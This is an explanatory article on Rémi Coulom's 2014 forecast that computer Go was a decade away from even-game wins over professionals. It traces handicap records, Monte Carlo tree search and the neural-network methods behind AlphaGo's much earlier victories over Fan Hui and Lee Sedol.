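# Rémi Coulom's 2014 estimate that computers were about ten years from beating professional Go players on even terms

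## What Coulom said in 2014

Rémi Coulom is a French computer scientist who wrote Crazy Stone, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a Japanese professional of the highest rank, in a game where the program had a large head start. Coulom guessed afterwards that computers would need about another ten years to win without one. AlphaGo, a program from the Google company DeepMind, did so in less than two years, when it beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Accounts of those matches have since compared them with a ten-year forecast.

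How far off Coulom's estimate was depends a little on what he meant by it, and to understand that, you need to know something about how Go players measure strength.

### Go, its ranks and its handicaps

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines. They try to capture each other's stones or surround empty space to "make points of territory", as Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put it in *AlphaGo* (2016). A player captures a stone or a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Under the Japanese rules, used in the 2014 games, each surrounded empty point and each captured stone counts for one point.

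The size of the board is one reason Go was hard for computers for so long. *Computer Beats Grandmaster Yoda at Go*, an article in the games magazine The Escapist, compares the number of ways a game can go after one move by each side, which is 400 in chess and 129,960 (361 × 360) in Go.

Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu, a beginner's rank, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, usually written 1p to 9p. Yoda was 9p. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan amateur two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart, so 1p and 9p differ by no more than two or three stones.

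In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and has an agreed number of stones on the board before White's first move. With a four-stone handicap, Black has a stone on the marked point near each corner. In an even game, the board starts empty and Black moves first. White receives komi, points that make up for moving second, usually 6.5 under Japanese rules. In a handicap game, White normally gets only half a point, which rules out a tie.

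Komi also gives a rough estimate of a handicap's value in points. If 6.5 points make an even game fair, the first move is worth about 6.5 points. An extra move is worth about twice that, because it turns the player who would have moved second into the one who moves first. With four stones, Black has the usual first move plus three extra ones, worth about 6.5 + 3 × 13 = 45.5 points. Games between strong professionals can be decided by far less. According to the Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2014* (2014), a news page of Japan's main professional Go association, three of the six games in that winter's Kisei title match ended in resignation, and the others were decided by 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5 points.

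So a program that needs four stones against a 9p is about one or two stones weaker than the weakest professionals. That would make it a 5-dan or 6-dan amateur, which fits Crazy Stone's 6-dan rank on the online server KGS in March 2014.

### The games of 21 March

Yoda played Crazy Stone in the Densei-sen, a series of official games between first-class professionals and the best Go programs. According to Nihon Ki-in, the association and the University of Electro-Communications (UEC) in Chofu, Tokyo, agreed in June 2012 to hold the series for five years. Hideki Kato, of the team behind the program Zen, explained the name in a message that Baudis (2012) quoted on a mailing list for Go programmers: *den* stands for electric or electronic, *sei* for saint and *sen* for match. Every March the university held the UEC Cup, a tournament for Go programs, and the top two programs each played one game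 against the professional. Each side had 30 minutes, then 30 seconds a move, which is quick for professional Go.

Sixteen programs entered the cup on 15 and 16 March 2014. Martin Müller, a researcher based in Canada, attended and had his own program in the competition. In *The game between Yoda and Crazy Stone*, Müller (2014) writes that Crazy Stone won all seven of its games on the first day, including one against Zen. It met Zen again in the final the next day, misjudged a race between two groups to capture each other, and lost. The two programs were about equally strong, and both qualified to play Yoda on 21 March, each receiving four handicap stones.

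Crazy Stone played first, as Black, and officially won by 2.5 points. Müller's blog gives the margin as 3 points; the difference is the half point of komi that Black gave White, which the American Go E-Journal also reported. Müller (2014), in *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*, his page of game records, notes that after move 203 Black led by 10 points on the board with only three small endgame moves left. Crazy Stone then lost 7 of those points by playing inside its own territory, where under Japanese rules each stone fills a point that would have counted. Programs of its type choose the move with the best estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so a safe lead can shrink without putting the result in danger.

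The 10-point lead is a better measure of the gap than the final score. If Black began about 45 points ahead, Yoda had won back about 35 of them in 203 moves, and almost no points were left to play for.

Yoda won the second game. Zen was a few points ahead but made several mistakes in the endgame and resigned in a position that looked to Müller like a loss by about 1.5 points. One narrow win and one narrow loss suggest that four stones was close to the right handicap between Yoda and the best programs of the time, though two fast games are too few to determine it to within a stone.

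### The estimate

Coulom was well placed to judge that gap. According to *Rémi Coulom's Home Page*, he was an associate professor of computer science at the University of Lille and a member of its SequeL research group before he changed employer in 2014. In a 2006 paper, he named Monte Carlo tree search, the method that all the leading programs at the cup used.

Wired published Coulom's estimate on 12 May 2014 in "The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win", a long article by Alan Levinovitz, who had covered the cup. The next day, the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) described the article for Go players but left out the estimate. The Escapist reported the estimate, writing that after the win over Yoda, Coulom believed it would be "another decade" before a computer could win without a handicap. It also quoted him as adding, "But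 I do not like to make predictions."

The Escapist's paraphrase of Coulom may not be exact, because the magazine got other things in the article wrong. It placed the Yoda game at the UEC Cup itself. It also credited Levinovitz with the view that Go was the last bastion of human dominance over computers, which he had called "deeply misguided", according to the American Go E-Journal. Nothing suggests that the number or the caveat is mistaken, but the exact words "without a handicap" and the lack of a named opponent are weak evidence of precisely what Coulom meant.

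Coulom gave a single number in conversation and half withdrew it in the next sentence. He put no probability on it. "Another decade" may have been his middle guess, in which case he thought an earlier date had about an even chance, or it may have been a polite way of saying that nobody knew. He had the means to be more exact. He had written a tool for computing Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players gives the expected share of wins, and had also researched how to rate players whose strength changes over time. But he was answering a reporter's question after a match, which calls for less precision than a paper.

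The larger gap in Coulom's estimate is that it doesn't specify the opponent. Computers had already beaten people without a handicap. Five days before the Densei-sen, Zen beat Yoshikuni Tanaka, an amateur of about 6 dan, in an even game on the full board. Programs had also beaten professionals in even games on the small 9 by 9 board. MoGo won one of three such games against Fan Hui in August 2009, according to computer-go.info, a site that lists games between people and programs. Coulom must therefore have meant a win against a professional on a 19 by 19 board. It is unclear which professional he had in mind, and there are two reasonable answers.

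He may have meant any professional at all. Then the test is an even game against someone like Fan, a 2p, and the programs of 2014 had perhaps one or two stones to make up. Or he may have meant a top professional, a player of Yoda's class or better. That would take about four stones against Yoda himself, and more against the world's best, since 9p is the ceiling of the scale and players of quite different strength share it. (Yoda still had a place in the league that produces the Kisei challenger, but he was missing from the ten highest prize-money earners that the American Go E-Journal listed in the same report as his two games.)

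Both readings give the same date, around the spring of 2024, but they imply different rates of improvement. Gaining four stones in ten years is 0.4 of a stone a year, while gaining one or two is at most half that. The four-stone reading seems likelier, because Coulom was talking about a game in which a 9p had given his program four stones, and the obvious meaning of winning "without a handicap" is winning that same game without those stones.

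He also didn't specify whether winning meant taking a single game or a match. Suppose a program is 100 Elo points weaker than a professional, which gives it a 36% chance of winning each even game. Over five games it has an 89% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.64⁵), but only a 25% chance of winning a best-of-five match. A forecaster predicting a single win should therefore name an earlier date than one predicting a match victory.

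### How others retold it

Later accounts filled these gaps differently. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, from the French national research organisation, appeared just before the Lee match in 2016. It reported that the world of artificial intelligence had not expected progress like the win over Fan for "another ten years or so". This follows the first reading, a win over any professional, but attributes the estimate to a whole field instead of Coulom. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says that "experts in computer games" expected grandmaster-level play to be "at least ten years away", and victory over the world's strongest players to be even further off. This turns a rough guess into a minimum. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, follows the second reading and writes that AlphaGo beat a world champion "a decade before many experts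 thought possible". That is a stronger claim than Coulom's, since he said when he expected such a win but did not call an earlier one impossible.

Not all of these should be treated as garbled versions of one remark. Press coverage in February 2016, before the Lee match, also described experts as predicting that a first win over a professional would take a decade. Others may well have shared Coulom's view, but his is the prediction that can be traced to a named person, a date and an occasion.

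Most retellings omit the date of Coulom's estimate. Ten years from the spring of 2014 ends in 2024, so AlphaGo beat the estimate by about eight and a half years on the first reading and eight on the second. Saying that AlphaGo won "a decade before" experts thought possible implies a forecast of 2026, which wrongly counts Coulom's ten years from Lee's loss in 2016.

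## Monte Carlo tree search and the progress behind the estimate

When Coulom made his estimate in 2014, every strong Go program used Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006. Programs had improved slowly before then. They improved quickly over the next six years, but from 2012 their record against professionals hardly changed. An estimate in 2014 depended heavily on which of these periods the forecaster thought was the best guide to future progress.

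### Why the chess method failed

A chess program looks ahead by listing its own moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores each position it reaches, mostly by adding up the pieces, and works backwards, assuming that both sides choose their best move. Alpha-beta search saves much of this work because once the program has found one strong reply to a move, it can often drop that move without looking at the other replies.

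*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) puts the number of possible moves per turn at roughly 40 in chess and more than 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means about 2.6 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. At its best, alpha-beta search cuts these numbers to about their square roots, 1,600 and 62,500, but the gap still widens as the search goes deeper.

Scoring the positions is the worse problem. All stones in Go are alike, so counting them is a poor way to judge who is ahead. The score depends on which groups will survive, and Gelly and Silver (2011) point out in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that the effect of a move may only show 50 or 100 moves later. The small 9 by 9 board is good evidence that scoring was the main obstacle. Coulom noted in his 2006 paper, *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators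 in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, that this board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet chess techniques had still failed to produce a program stronger than experienced humans.

Programmers had tried to supply the missing judgement by hand, with databases of thousands of patterns. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered prizes for programs that could beat trainee professionals, who were about as strong as 6-dan amateurs. According to computer-go.info, programs won the prize for a 17-stone handicap in 1991, those for 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and the one for 11 in 1997. No program ever won the nine-stone prize. Nick Wedd, who runs the site, writes in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that extra processor power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

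### How the search works

A game of Go is hard to score while it is unfinished but easy to score once it ends. A program can therefore judge a position by playing random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, then recording who won. One such playout is very weak evidence, but the average of thousands is useful. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, 73% of the random games after one move end in a win, compared with only 54% after another, so the first move is probably better.

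Bernd Brügmann's program Gobble did this in 1993, but Gelly and Silver put its strength at only about 25 kyu. Random opponents miss good replies. A move that makes a threat with exactly one good answer looks excellent in random games, because the opponent usually plays somewhere else. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) deals with this by remembering which replies worked. It repeats four steps for as long as the program has time:

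1. Select. The program starts from the current position and goes down a stored tree of moves, choosing a promising move for whichever side is to play.
2. Expand. When it leaves the tree, it adds the new position to it.
3. Play out. It plays random or nearly random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. Back up. It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree, and forgets the rest of the playout.

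After enough repetitions, the one good answer to the threat has a better record than the other replies. The program then chooses that answer more often, and the value of the threatening move falls. The tree grows deepest where the moves are good. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most playouts rather than the one with the highest winning rate, because 7 wins out of 10 is much weaker evidence of a good move than 65,000 out of 100,000.

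### Coulom's first version

The selecting and backing-up steps each need a rule. Coulom gave each move playouts roughly in proportion to the chance that it was better than the current favourite. Suppose the favourite's estimated value is μ₀ points and another move's is μ, with variances σ₀² and σ² for the uncertainty of the two estimates. The other move's weight is then:

exp(−2.4 × (μ₀ − μ) / √(2(σ₀² + σ²))) + ε

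The favourite's weight is about 1. If the other move is 4 points behind and both estimates are uncertain by about 2 points (a variance of 4), its weight is about 0.09, so it gets roughly 9 playouts for every 100 the favourite gets. If both uncertainties double, the weight rises to 0.30. The small term ε keeps every weight above zero, so a good move with unlucky early playouts can still be tried again. The earlier program Indigo, by Bruno Bouzy, permanently discarded such moves.

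Backing up is how the program estimates a position's value after trying several moves from it. The average of all the playouts is too low, because some of them went through bad moves. The value of the best-scoring move is too high when each move has had only a few playouts, because that move was probably just the luckiest.

Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions from games that Crazy Stone had played against itself, comparing each value with a better estimate from twice as many playouts. At 128 playouts, the average was 3.32 points too low and the maximum was 37.00 points too high, on a board with only 81 intersections. To reduce the errors, he mixed the average with the value of the most-tried move, and the result was only 1.43 points too low. At 262,144 playouts, all three errors were below 0.6 points. The test slightly favours this method because Coulom also used the mixture to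 calculate the better estimate.

In 100-game matches on the 9 by 9 board, Crazy Stone won 61% against Indigo. Against GNU Go, a free program of the older, hand-built kind, it won 25% with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. The standard errors are between four and five percentage points, so the rise is suggestive but not conclusive. It was still encouraging, because older programs had gained so little from extra computing. Crazy Stone lost mostly through long tactical sequences that GNU Go could calculate, and won through better evaluation of the whole board.

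Coulom wrote that the same global tree search "does not seem reasonable" for the full 19 by 19 board, and suggested searching over tactical goals instead. About a year later, he had a program that made global search work at that size.

### What made it work on the full board

A simpler selection rule came in 2006 from two researchers in Budapest. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler wants to use the machine that has paid best so far, but has to try the others often enough to know that they aren't better. Their rule, UCT (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), selects the move with the highest value of:

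wins / n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that went through the move, N is the number that went through the position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1:

| Move | Wins / visits | Winning rate | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 12 / 30 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| C | 5 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

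The program selects C, although A has the better record, because ten playouts give so little information about C. If C then kept losing, the program would go back to A after six more playouts.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, under their rule, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls towards zero as the number of playouts grows. They tested the rule on artificial game trees and a sailing problem, not on Go. MoGo, from a group in France, was the first Go program to use it. Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, explain that MoGo counted each playout as a win or a loss, regardless of the margin, which made its estimates more robust. With that change, the plain average worked well enough for programs to keep Coulom's framework without his mixture. Gelly and Silver later called the average the most robust statistic in Go.

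MoGo also improved on purely random playouts. To choose each move in a playout, it first tried to save stones under immediate threat, then looked for simple 3 by 3 patterns around the opponent's last move, and then for captures. With 70,000 playouts a move on the 9 by 9 board, this raised its winning rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%. Using the same patterns all over the board made the estimates less accurate, so the benefit came from sensible local replies and not just from the patterns themselves.

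The full-size board still had too many moves to try. In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), Coulom used 652 games between strong amateurs to teach his program which moves to try first. He treated each move as a team of features, such as its distance from the last move or the shape of the stones around it, and counted each move played as a win for its team over all the others. The resulting ratings gave every legal move a probability. The most probable move matched the human player's 34.9% of the time, but a program that simply played that move was "terribly weak".

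The patterns were much more useful in the search than in the playouts. Crazy Stone first searched only the most probable moves in a position, then added others as the playouts accumulated. Coulom's formula added the tenth move after about 2,000 playouts and the twentieth after about 60,000, so the search hardly touched most of the 361 points. On the full board, Crazy Stone won none of 192 games against GNU Go without the patterns, and none of 192 when it used them only in the playouts. When it also used them to limit the search, it won 37.5% of its games, and 57.1% with four times as much thinking time.

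### The record against professionals

Crazy Stone and similar programs could now play professionals at handicaps that human players use. The table gives selected wins from the list on computer-go.info. The last column uses Wedd's conversions, in which a 9p counts as a 9-dan amateur, each professional rank is worth a third of a stone, and a handicap of n stones counts as n − ½. On this scale, 1 means 1 dan and 0 means 1 kyu.

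| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Implied amateur dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8p | 9 | 0.2 |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 8 | −0.2 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 7 | 0.8 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1p | 6 | 0.8 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 6 | 1.8 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6p | 5 | 3.5 |
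| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9p | 4 | 5.5 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9p | 4 | 5.5 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9p | 4 | 5.5 |

Most of the fall in handicap from nine stones to six in the first six months came from playing weaker opponents. The biggest gains came between late 2010 and March 2012. Takemiya lost twice on one day that month, by 11 points at five stones and by 20 at four. "I had no idea that computer go had come this far," he said, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

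Ranks on KGS are based on many more games and show much the same pattern. MoGo was 2 kyu there in 2007 and Zen reached 6 dan in 2012, a gain of seven ranks in about five years. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) reports that Zen was still 6 dan in November 2013 and puts the gap to a top professional at about four stones.

By March 2014 the handicap had stayed at four stones for two years. Wedd's list has one possible exception, a three-stone win by Zen in June 2013. He lists the loser, Takuto Ooomote, only as a 9-dan on the Tygem server, while the British Go Association calls Zen's opponent a top professional. Even if the Association is right, one game is weak evidence that the programs had gained a stone, since Yoda won one and lost one of his two games at four stones the following spring.

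Schaeffer and colleagues, writing in mid-2014, also thought progress had slowed in the past few years. Extra computing power was producing smaller gains. Couëtoux and colleagues report how often MoGo beat a copy of itself that had half as many playouts. On the full board, doubling from 1,000 playouts gave a winning rate of 90.5%, but doubling from 256,000 gave only 58.5%. The gain from doubling fell from about 390 Elo points to about 60.

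Some weaknesses were also hard to fix with more playouts. When two groups race to capture each other, a player may have to fill eight empty points next to the enemy group, and the order often makes no difference. The program wastes time comparing the 40,320 possible orders, while a human just counts to eight. Programs also had trouble with several fights at once, and with moves whose effects came so late that only the random part of the playout reached them.

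Strong amateurs could still beat the best programs without a handicap. Later in 2014, Crazy Stone played even games against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur and eleven-time German champion. It won the first by 1.5 points but lost the match 1–3, about what one would expect from a program at 5.5 dan.

### How far away was an even game?

One can extend this record to an even game, though there is no evidence that Coulom did so. By Wedd's count, a program that needs four handicap stones is 3.5 stones short of an even game. Dividing the handicap's value in points by 13 points per stone gives the same figure (45.5 ÷ 13).

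From August 2008 to March 2012, the winning handicap fell from nine stones to four, or about 1.4 stones a year. If the programs had returned to that rate after the Yoda game, they would have made up the remaining 3.5 stones by late 2016. The average rate over the whole period to March 2014 was 0.9 stones a year, which gives a date in early 2018. The rate over the last two years alone was zero, which gives no date. Coulom's ten-year estimate implies 0.35 stones a year, a quarter of the early rate but more than the programs had managed since 2012.

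These dates are for a player of Yoda's rank. Under Wedd's conversions, a 2p like Fan Hui was only 1.2 stones ahead of the programs, which would have closed that gap during 2015 at either of the positive rates of progress. They would have taken ten years to beat even one professional only if progress had almost stopped.

None of these dates deserves much confidence. The early rate is based on only two games, one at the start of the period and one at the end. If MoGo was really one stone stronger or weaker in August 2008 than its game suggests, the projected date moves from late 2016 to spring 2017 or spring 2016, respectively. First wins also overstate the programs' strength because they leave out losses. A month after beating Kim with a nine-stone handicap, MoGo lost to him twice with seven stones. The sources also disagree about Zen's handicap against Aoba in November 2010, which Couëtoux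 and colleagues report as five stones and Wedd as six.

The programs also ran on very different hardware. MoGo beat Kim on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, while Zen beat Takemiya on four PCs with 22 cores in total. Better software must therefore explain most of the five-stone gain, and there is less reason to expect steady progress in software than in chip speed. Wedd also assumes that a stone represents the same amount of progress at every level. If the last few stones before professional strength are harder to gain than the first few, a straight-line projection gives dates that are too early.

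## How neural networks ended the wait, 2014 to 2017

In December 2014, nine months after the Yoda game, two research groups independently published neural networks that could play decent Go without looking ahead. One group was mostly from DeepMind, and its network was the start of AlphaGo, which would beat professionals sooner than Coulom had estimated. According to Zemel's university lecture slides, *COMS 4995 Lecture 16*, the project began in the summer of 2014 as an internship by Chris Maddison, a student at the University of Toronto. Coulom had made his estimate that spring, before the project began.

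### Networks that predict moves

Both groups used convolutional neural networks, which had recently made computers much better at recognising images. The network receives the board as a stack of 19 by 19 grids, for example one marking the player's own stones and another the opponent's. Each layer calculates new numbers for every point from the numbers in a small square around it in the layer below. After enough layers, the numbers at one point can depend on stones across most of the board. The last layer gives each point a probability of being the next move, which makes this a policy network. To train it, researchers feed it millions of positions from human games and adjust its connections each time so that the move the human chose becomes slightly more probable.

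Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained eight-layer networks for about four days each on a single graphics processor. One predicted 41.1% of the moves in professional games, and the other predicted 44.4% in games between strong players on KGS. Coulom's patterns had predicted 34.9%. Unlike Coulom's patterns, the networks could also play well on their own. By always choosing the most probable move, they won 85% to 91% of their games against GNU Go and 12% to 14% against Fuego, a tree-search program given ten seconds a move.

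Better prediction doesn't fully explain the difference in strength. A smaller network by Clark and Storkey predicted only 36.8% of moves but still won about 70% of its games against GNU Go. They had deliberately left the location of the opponent's last move out of their networks' input. Strong players often reply close to the last move, so a predictor given that location can score well by choosing nearby points, without capturing much about the position.

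Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, did include recent moves. One of their shallow networks predicted 48.0% of moves but won only 62% of its games against GNU Go, which fits Clark and Storkey's suspicion, though the two groups used different data. Greater depth more than compensated, and a 12-layer network trained on KGS games predicted 55.2% of moves. For comparison, Aja Huang, the paper's second author and a 6-dan amateur who had been Coulom's student, predicted 52%, with a standard error of about six points.

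Maddison and colleagues then had the network play its first choice against programs that searched:

| Opponent | Opponent's playouts per move | Games won by the network |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | none | 97.2% |
| MoGo | 100,000 | 45.9% |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% |

So a network that didn't look ahead at all was about equal to MoGo with 100,000 playouts. It was still much weaker than the best programs, but it gave them what they needed, a way to narrow their search. The human's move was among its ten most probable choices 94% of the time, so a search could ignore most of the board and rarely miss the right move.

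The difficulty was that the network was much slower than the search. It took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, and in that time the search completed about 7,000 playouts. Maddison and colleagues let the search continue while the network ran, and added the network's output when it was ready. Even with this delay, the combination won 87% of its games against the network alone.

Clark and Storkey had proposed the same combination, and Martin Müller wrote on his blog that month that the new move predictors were "very promising" for Monte Carlo programs. By the end of 2014, Go programmers could see that combining the two was the next thing to try.

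### How AlphaGo works

DeepMind described AlphaGo in the journal Nature in January 2016. It trained the program in three stages.

1. **Human games.** DeepMind trained a policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games. It predicted 57% of the human moves. Hassabis gives the previous record as 44%, which was Clark and Storkey's result, but DeepMind's own network had already reached 55% in 2014.
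2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The improved copy beat the original in 80% of games and, without any search, played at about amateur 3 dan.
3. **Position evaluation.** The improved copy played 30 million games against itself. DeepMind took one position from each game and trained a second network, the value network, to estimate who would win from there. Neighbouring positions in a game are almost identical and share a result, so using many from the same game would have encouraged the network to memorise games rather than learn to judge positions.

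The first stage took four weeks on 50 GPUs, and the other two took a week each. Together they came to about 50,000 GPU-hours, roughly 500 times what Clark and Storkey used for one network.

During a game, AlphaGo runs a Monte Carlo tree search with two changes. The first is in how it selects moves. UCT, the rule in the previous section, gives an extra bonus to any move with few visits. AlphaGo also takes the policy network's opinion into account and selects the move with the highest value of:

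average result + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, two moves have had nine each, and c is 1. UCT gives both moves a bonus of 0.72. AlphaGo gives a bonus of 0.40 to a move with a 40% probability and 0.01 to a move with a 1% probability, so AlphaGo seldom returns to the second move unless that move's results are very good.

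The probabilities come from the original network, although the self-play copy was the stronger player. The original worked better in the search, probably because it spread its probability over several plausible moves instead of concentrating it on one.

The second change is in how AlphaGo evaluates a new position. It plays one game out to the end, as Crazy Stone did, and averages the result with the value network's estimate. The policy network is too slow for these playouts. According to Wimmer's seminar report on AlphaGo, it takes 3 milliseconds a move, compared with 2 microseconds for the simpler rule that AlphaGo uses instead. That rule relies on small local patterns similar to those in the original Crazy Stone.

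Much of Coulom's method was therefore still there:

| Task | Crazy Stone | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which moves to search | Probabilities from patterns | Probabilities from a deep network |
| Playing games out | Fast moves based on local patterns | Much the same |
| Judging a new position | Result of the playout | Average of the playout and the value network |
| Combining the results | Tree of average results | Tree of average results |

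### Tests against other programs

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and other programs at five seconds a move. Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Readers posted these figures from the Nature paper in the Go forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*.

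Yoda had also given Crazy Stone four stones when he lost to it. On Wedd's scale, a player who can give a 5.5-dan program four stones and win most of the games is stronger than 9 dan, which would put AlphaGo above Yoda. This probably overstates AlphaGo's strength, because the games were very fast and a program can be much better at beating other programs than at beating people.

Hardware explains little of the difference. The single-machine AlphaGo had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, while Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs. A larger version of AlphaGo, spread over many machines, used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won 77% of games against the single-machine version, an advantage of about 210 Elo points from roughly 25 times as many CPUs, or about 45 points per doubling. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) includes a chart with Crazy Stone at about 1,900 Elo and the larger AlphaGo at about 3,100. With a gap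 of 1,200 points, the weaker player should win about one game in a thousand. The single-machine version was already about 1,000 points above Crazy Stone.

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts removed and found that it was much weaker without the policy network. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, an online discussion post, suggests as the "boring answer" that the network helped so much because it narrows the search. AlphaGo was competitive with either playouts or the value network alone, but strongest with both.

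The version without the value network is the most useful comparison for Coulom's estimate, because it was essentially the kind of program he already had, with a much better move predictor. It was stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, so programs would have started to improve again after 2014 even without a value network, though perhaps not by enough to beat a professional so soon.

### Fan Hui

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, played AlphaGo at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each side had an hour plus 30 seconds a move. It was the first program to beat a professional in an even game on the full board. They also played five informal games at about 30 seconds a move, which AlphaGo won 3–2, according to a University of Alberta timeline. Eight wins in ten games suggest a lead of about 240 Elo points over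 Fan, with a wide margin of error.

No public results had suggested this. Only a month earlier, Müller had attended a contest in Taiwan where Zen, Aya and CGI, a new Taiwanese program, played three professionals with handicaps of four, five and six stones. According to computer-go.info, the programs won four of the nine games. Zen also lost an even game to a 6-dan amateur.

The Fan match took place about 19 months after Coulom estimated that such a win was about ten years away. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, nearly two years after the estimate.

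Coulom responded the same day in *Game Over*, a message to the mailing list for Go programmers (Coulom, 2016). He congratulated the team and added, "I am proud of my student Aja," but didn't mention his own forecast. He thought it was a pity that AlphaGo did not take part in the UEC Cup. He had read the Nature paper and wrote that its "most original idea is in learning a value network", which seemed to him "extremely efficient".

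Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, says AlphaGo's algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" and credits known methods and superb engineering. That is fair for the policy network and the search, which programmers had already combined in 2014, but it undersells the value network. Hideki Kato of the Zen team replied to Coulom that he had once imagined such a network but had not thought anyone could train one in practice. If the people writing the best programs did not expect it to work, getting it to work was a real advance, even if each method was familiar.

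### Lee Sedol

Scientific American places Fan outside the world's top 300 and judges that he could not have beaten someone like Lee Sedol even with a lifetime of training. Lee studied Fan's five formal games against AlphaGo and expected to beat it 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day.

He was judging an old version of AlphaGo. By March 2016 DeepMind had improved both networks and the search, and had moved the program to 48 of Google's own chips for neural networks. The new version could give the October version a handicap of three or four stones and still win more than half their games. In Silver and Hassabis's chart, it gained about 600 Elo points in those five months. DeepMind warned that ratings from games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate progress, but the program had obviously improved a great deal.

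The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, and each player had two hours per game plus three extra one-minute periods. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth to Lee and won the fifth, for a final score of 4–1. The victory came 24 months into the 120 that Coulom had expected. It met even the strictest reading of his estimate, which required a match victory over one of the world's best players.

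AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, learned without human games. It dropped the playouts used in Coulom's 2006 program but kept the growing search tree, and it used a single network for both move probabilities and evaluation. After three days of self-play, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, note that AlphaGo and its successors have relied mostly on Monte Carlo tree search, and present a program that trains without it.

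### The other programs

The programs that Coulom had in mind in 2014 also reached professional strength, but later. These are some of their games from computer-go.info:

| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9p | 3 | Cho |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9p | 4 | DolBaram |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9p | 3 | Zen |
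| June 2016 | Crazy Stone | Hajin Lee, 3p | Even | Lee |
| July 2016 | Zen | Cho Hye-Yeon, 9p | 2 | Zen |
| Late 2016 | Zen | Cho Chikun, 9p | Even | Cho, 2–1 |
| March 2017 | Fine Art | Ryo Ichiriki, 7p | Even | Fine Art |
| March 2017 | DeepZenGo | Ryo Ichiriki, 7p | Even | DeepZenGo |

At the Densei-sen one year after Coulom's estimate, Crazy Stone lost to Cho Chikun with a three-stone handicap. Four stones was still about the right handicap. Two years later, at the last Densei-sen, both qualifying programs beat a 7p in even games. Zen made similar progress against Yongil Ha. It beat him with a four-stone handicap in 2012, when he was a 5p, and in an even game in 2016, when he was a 6p.

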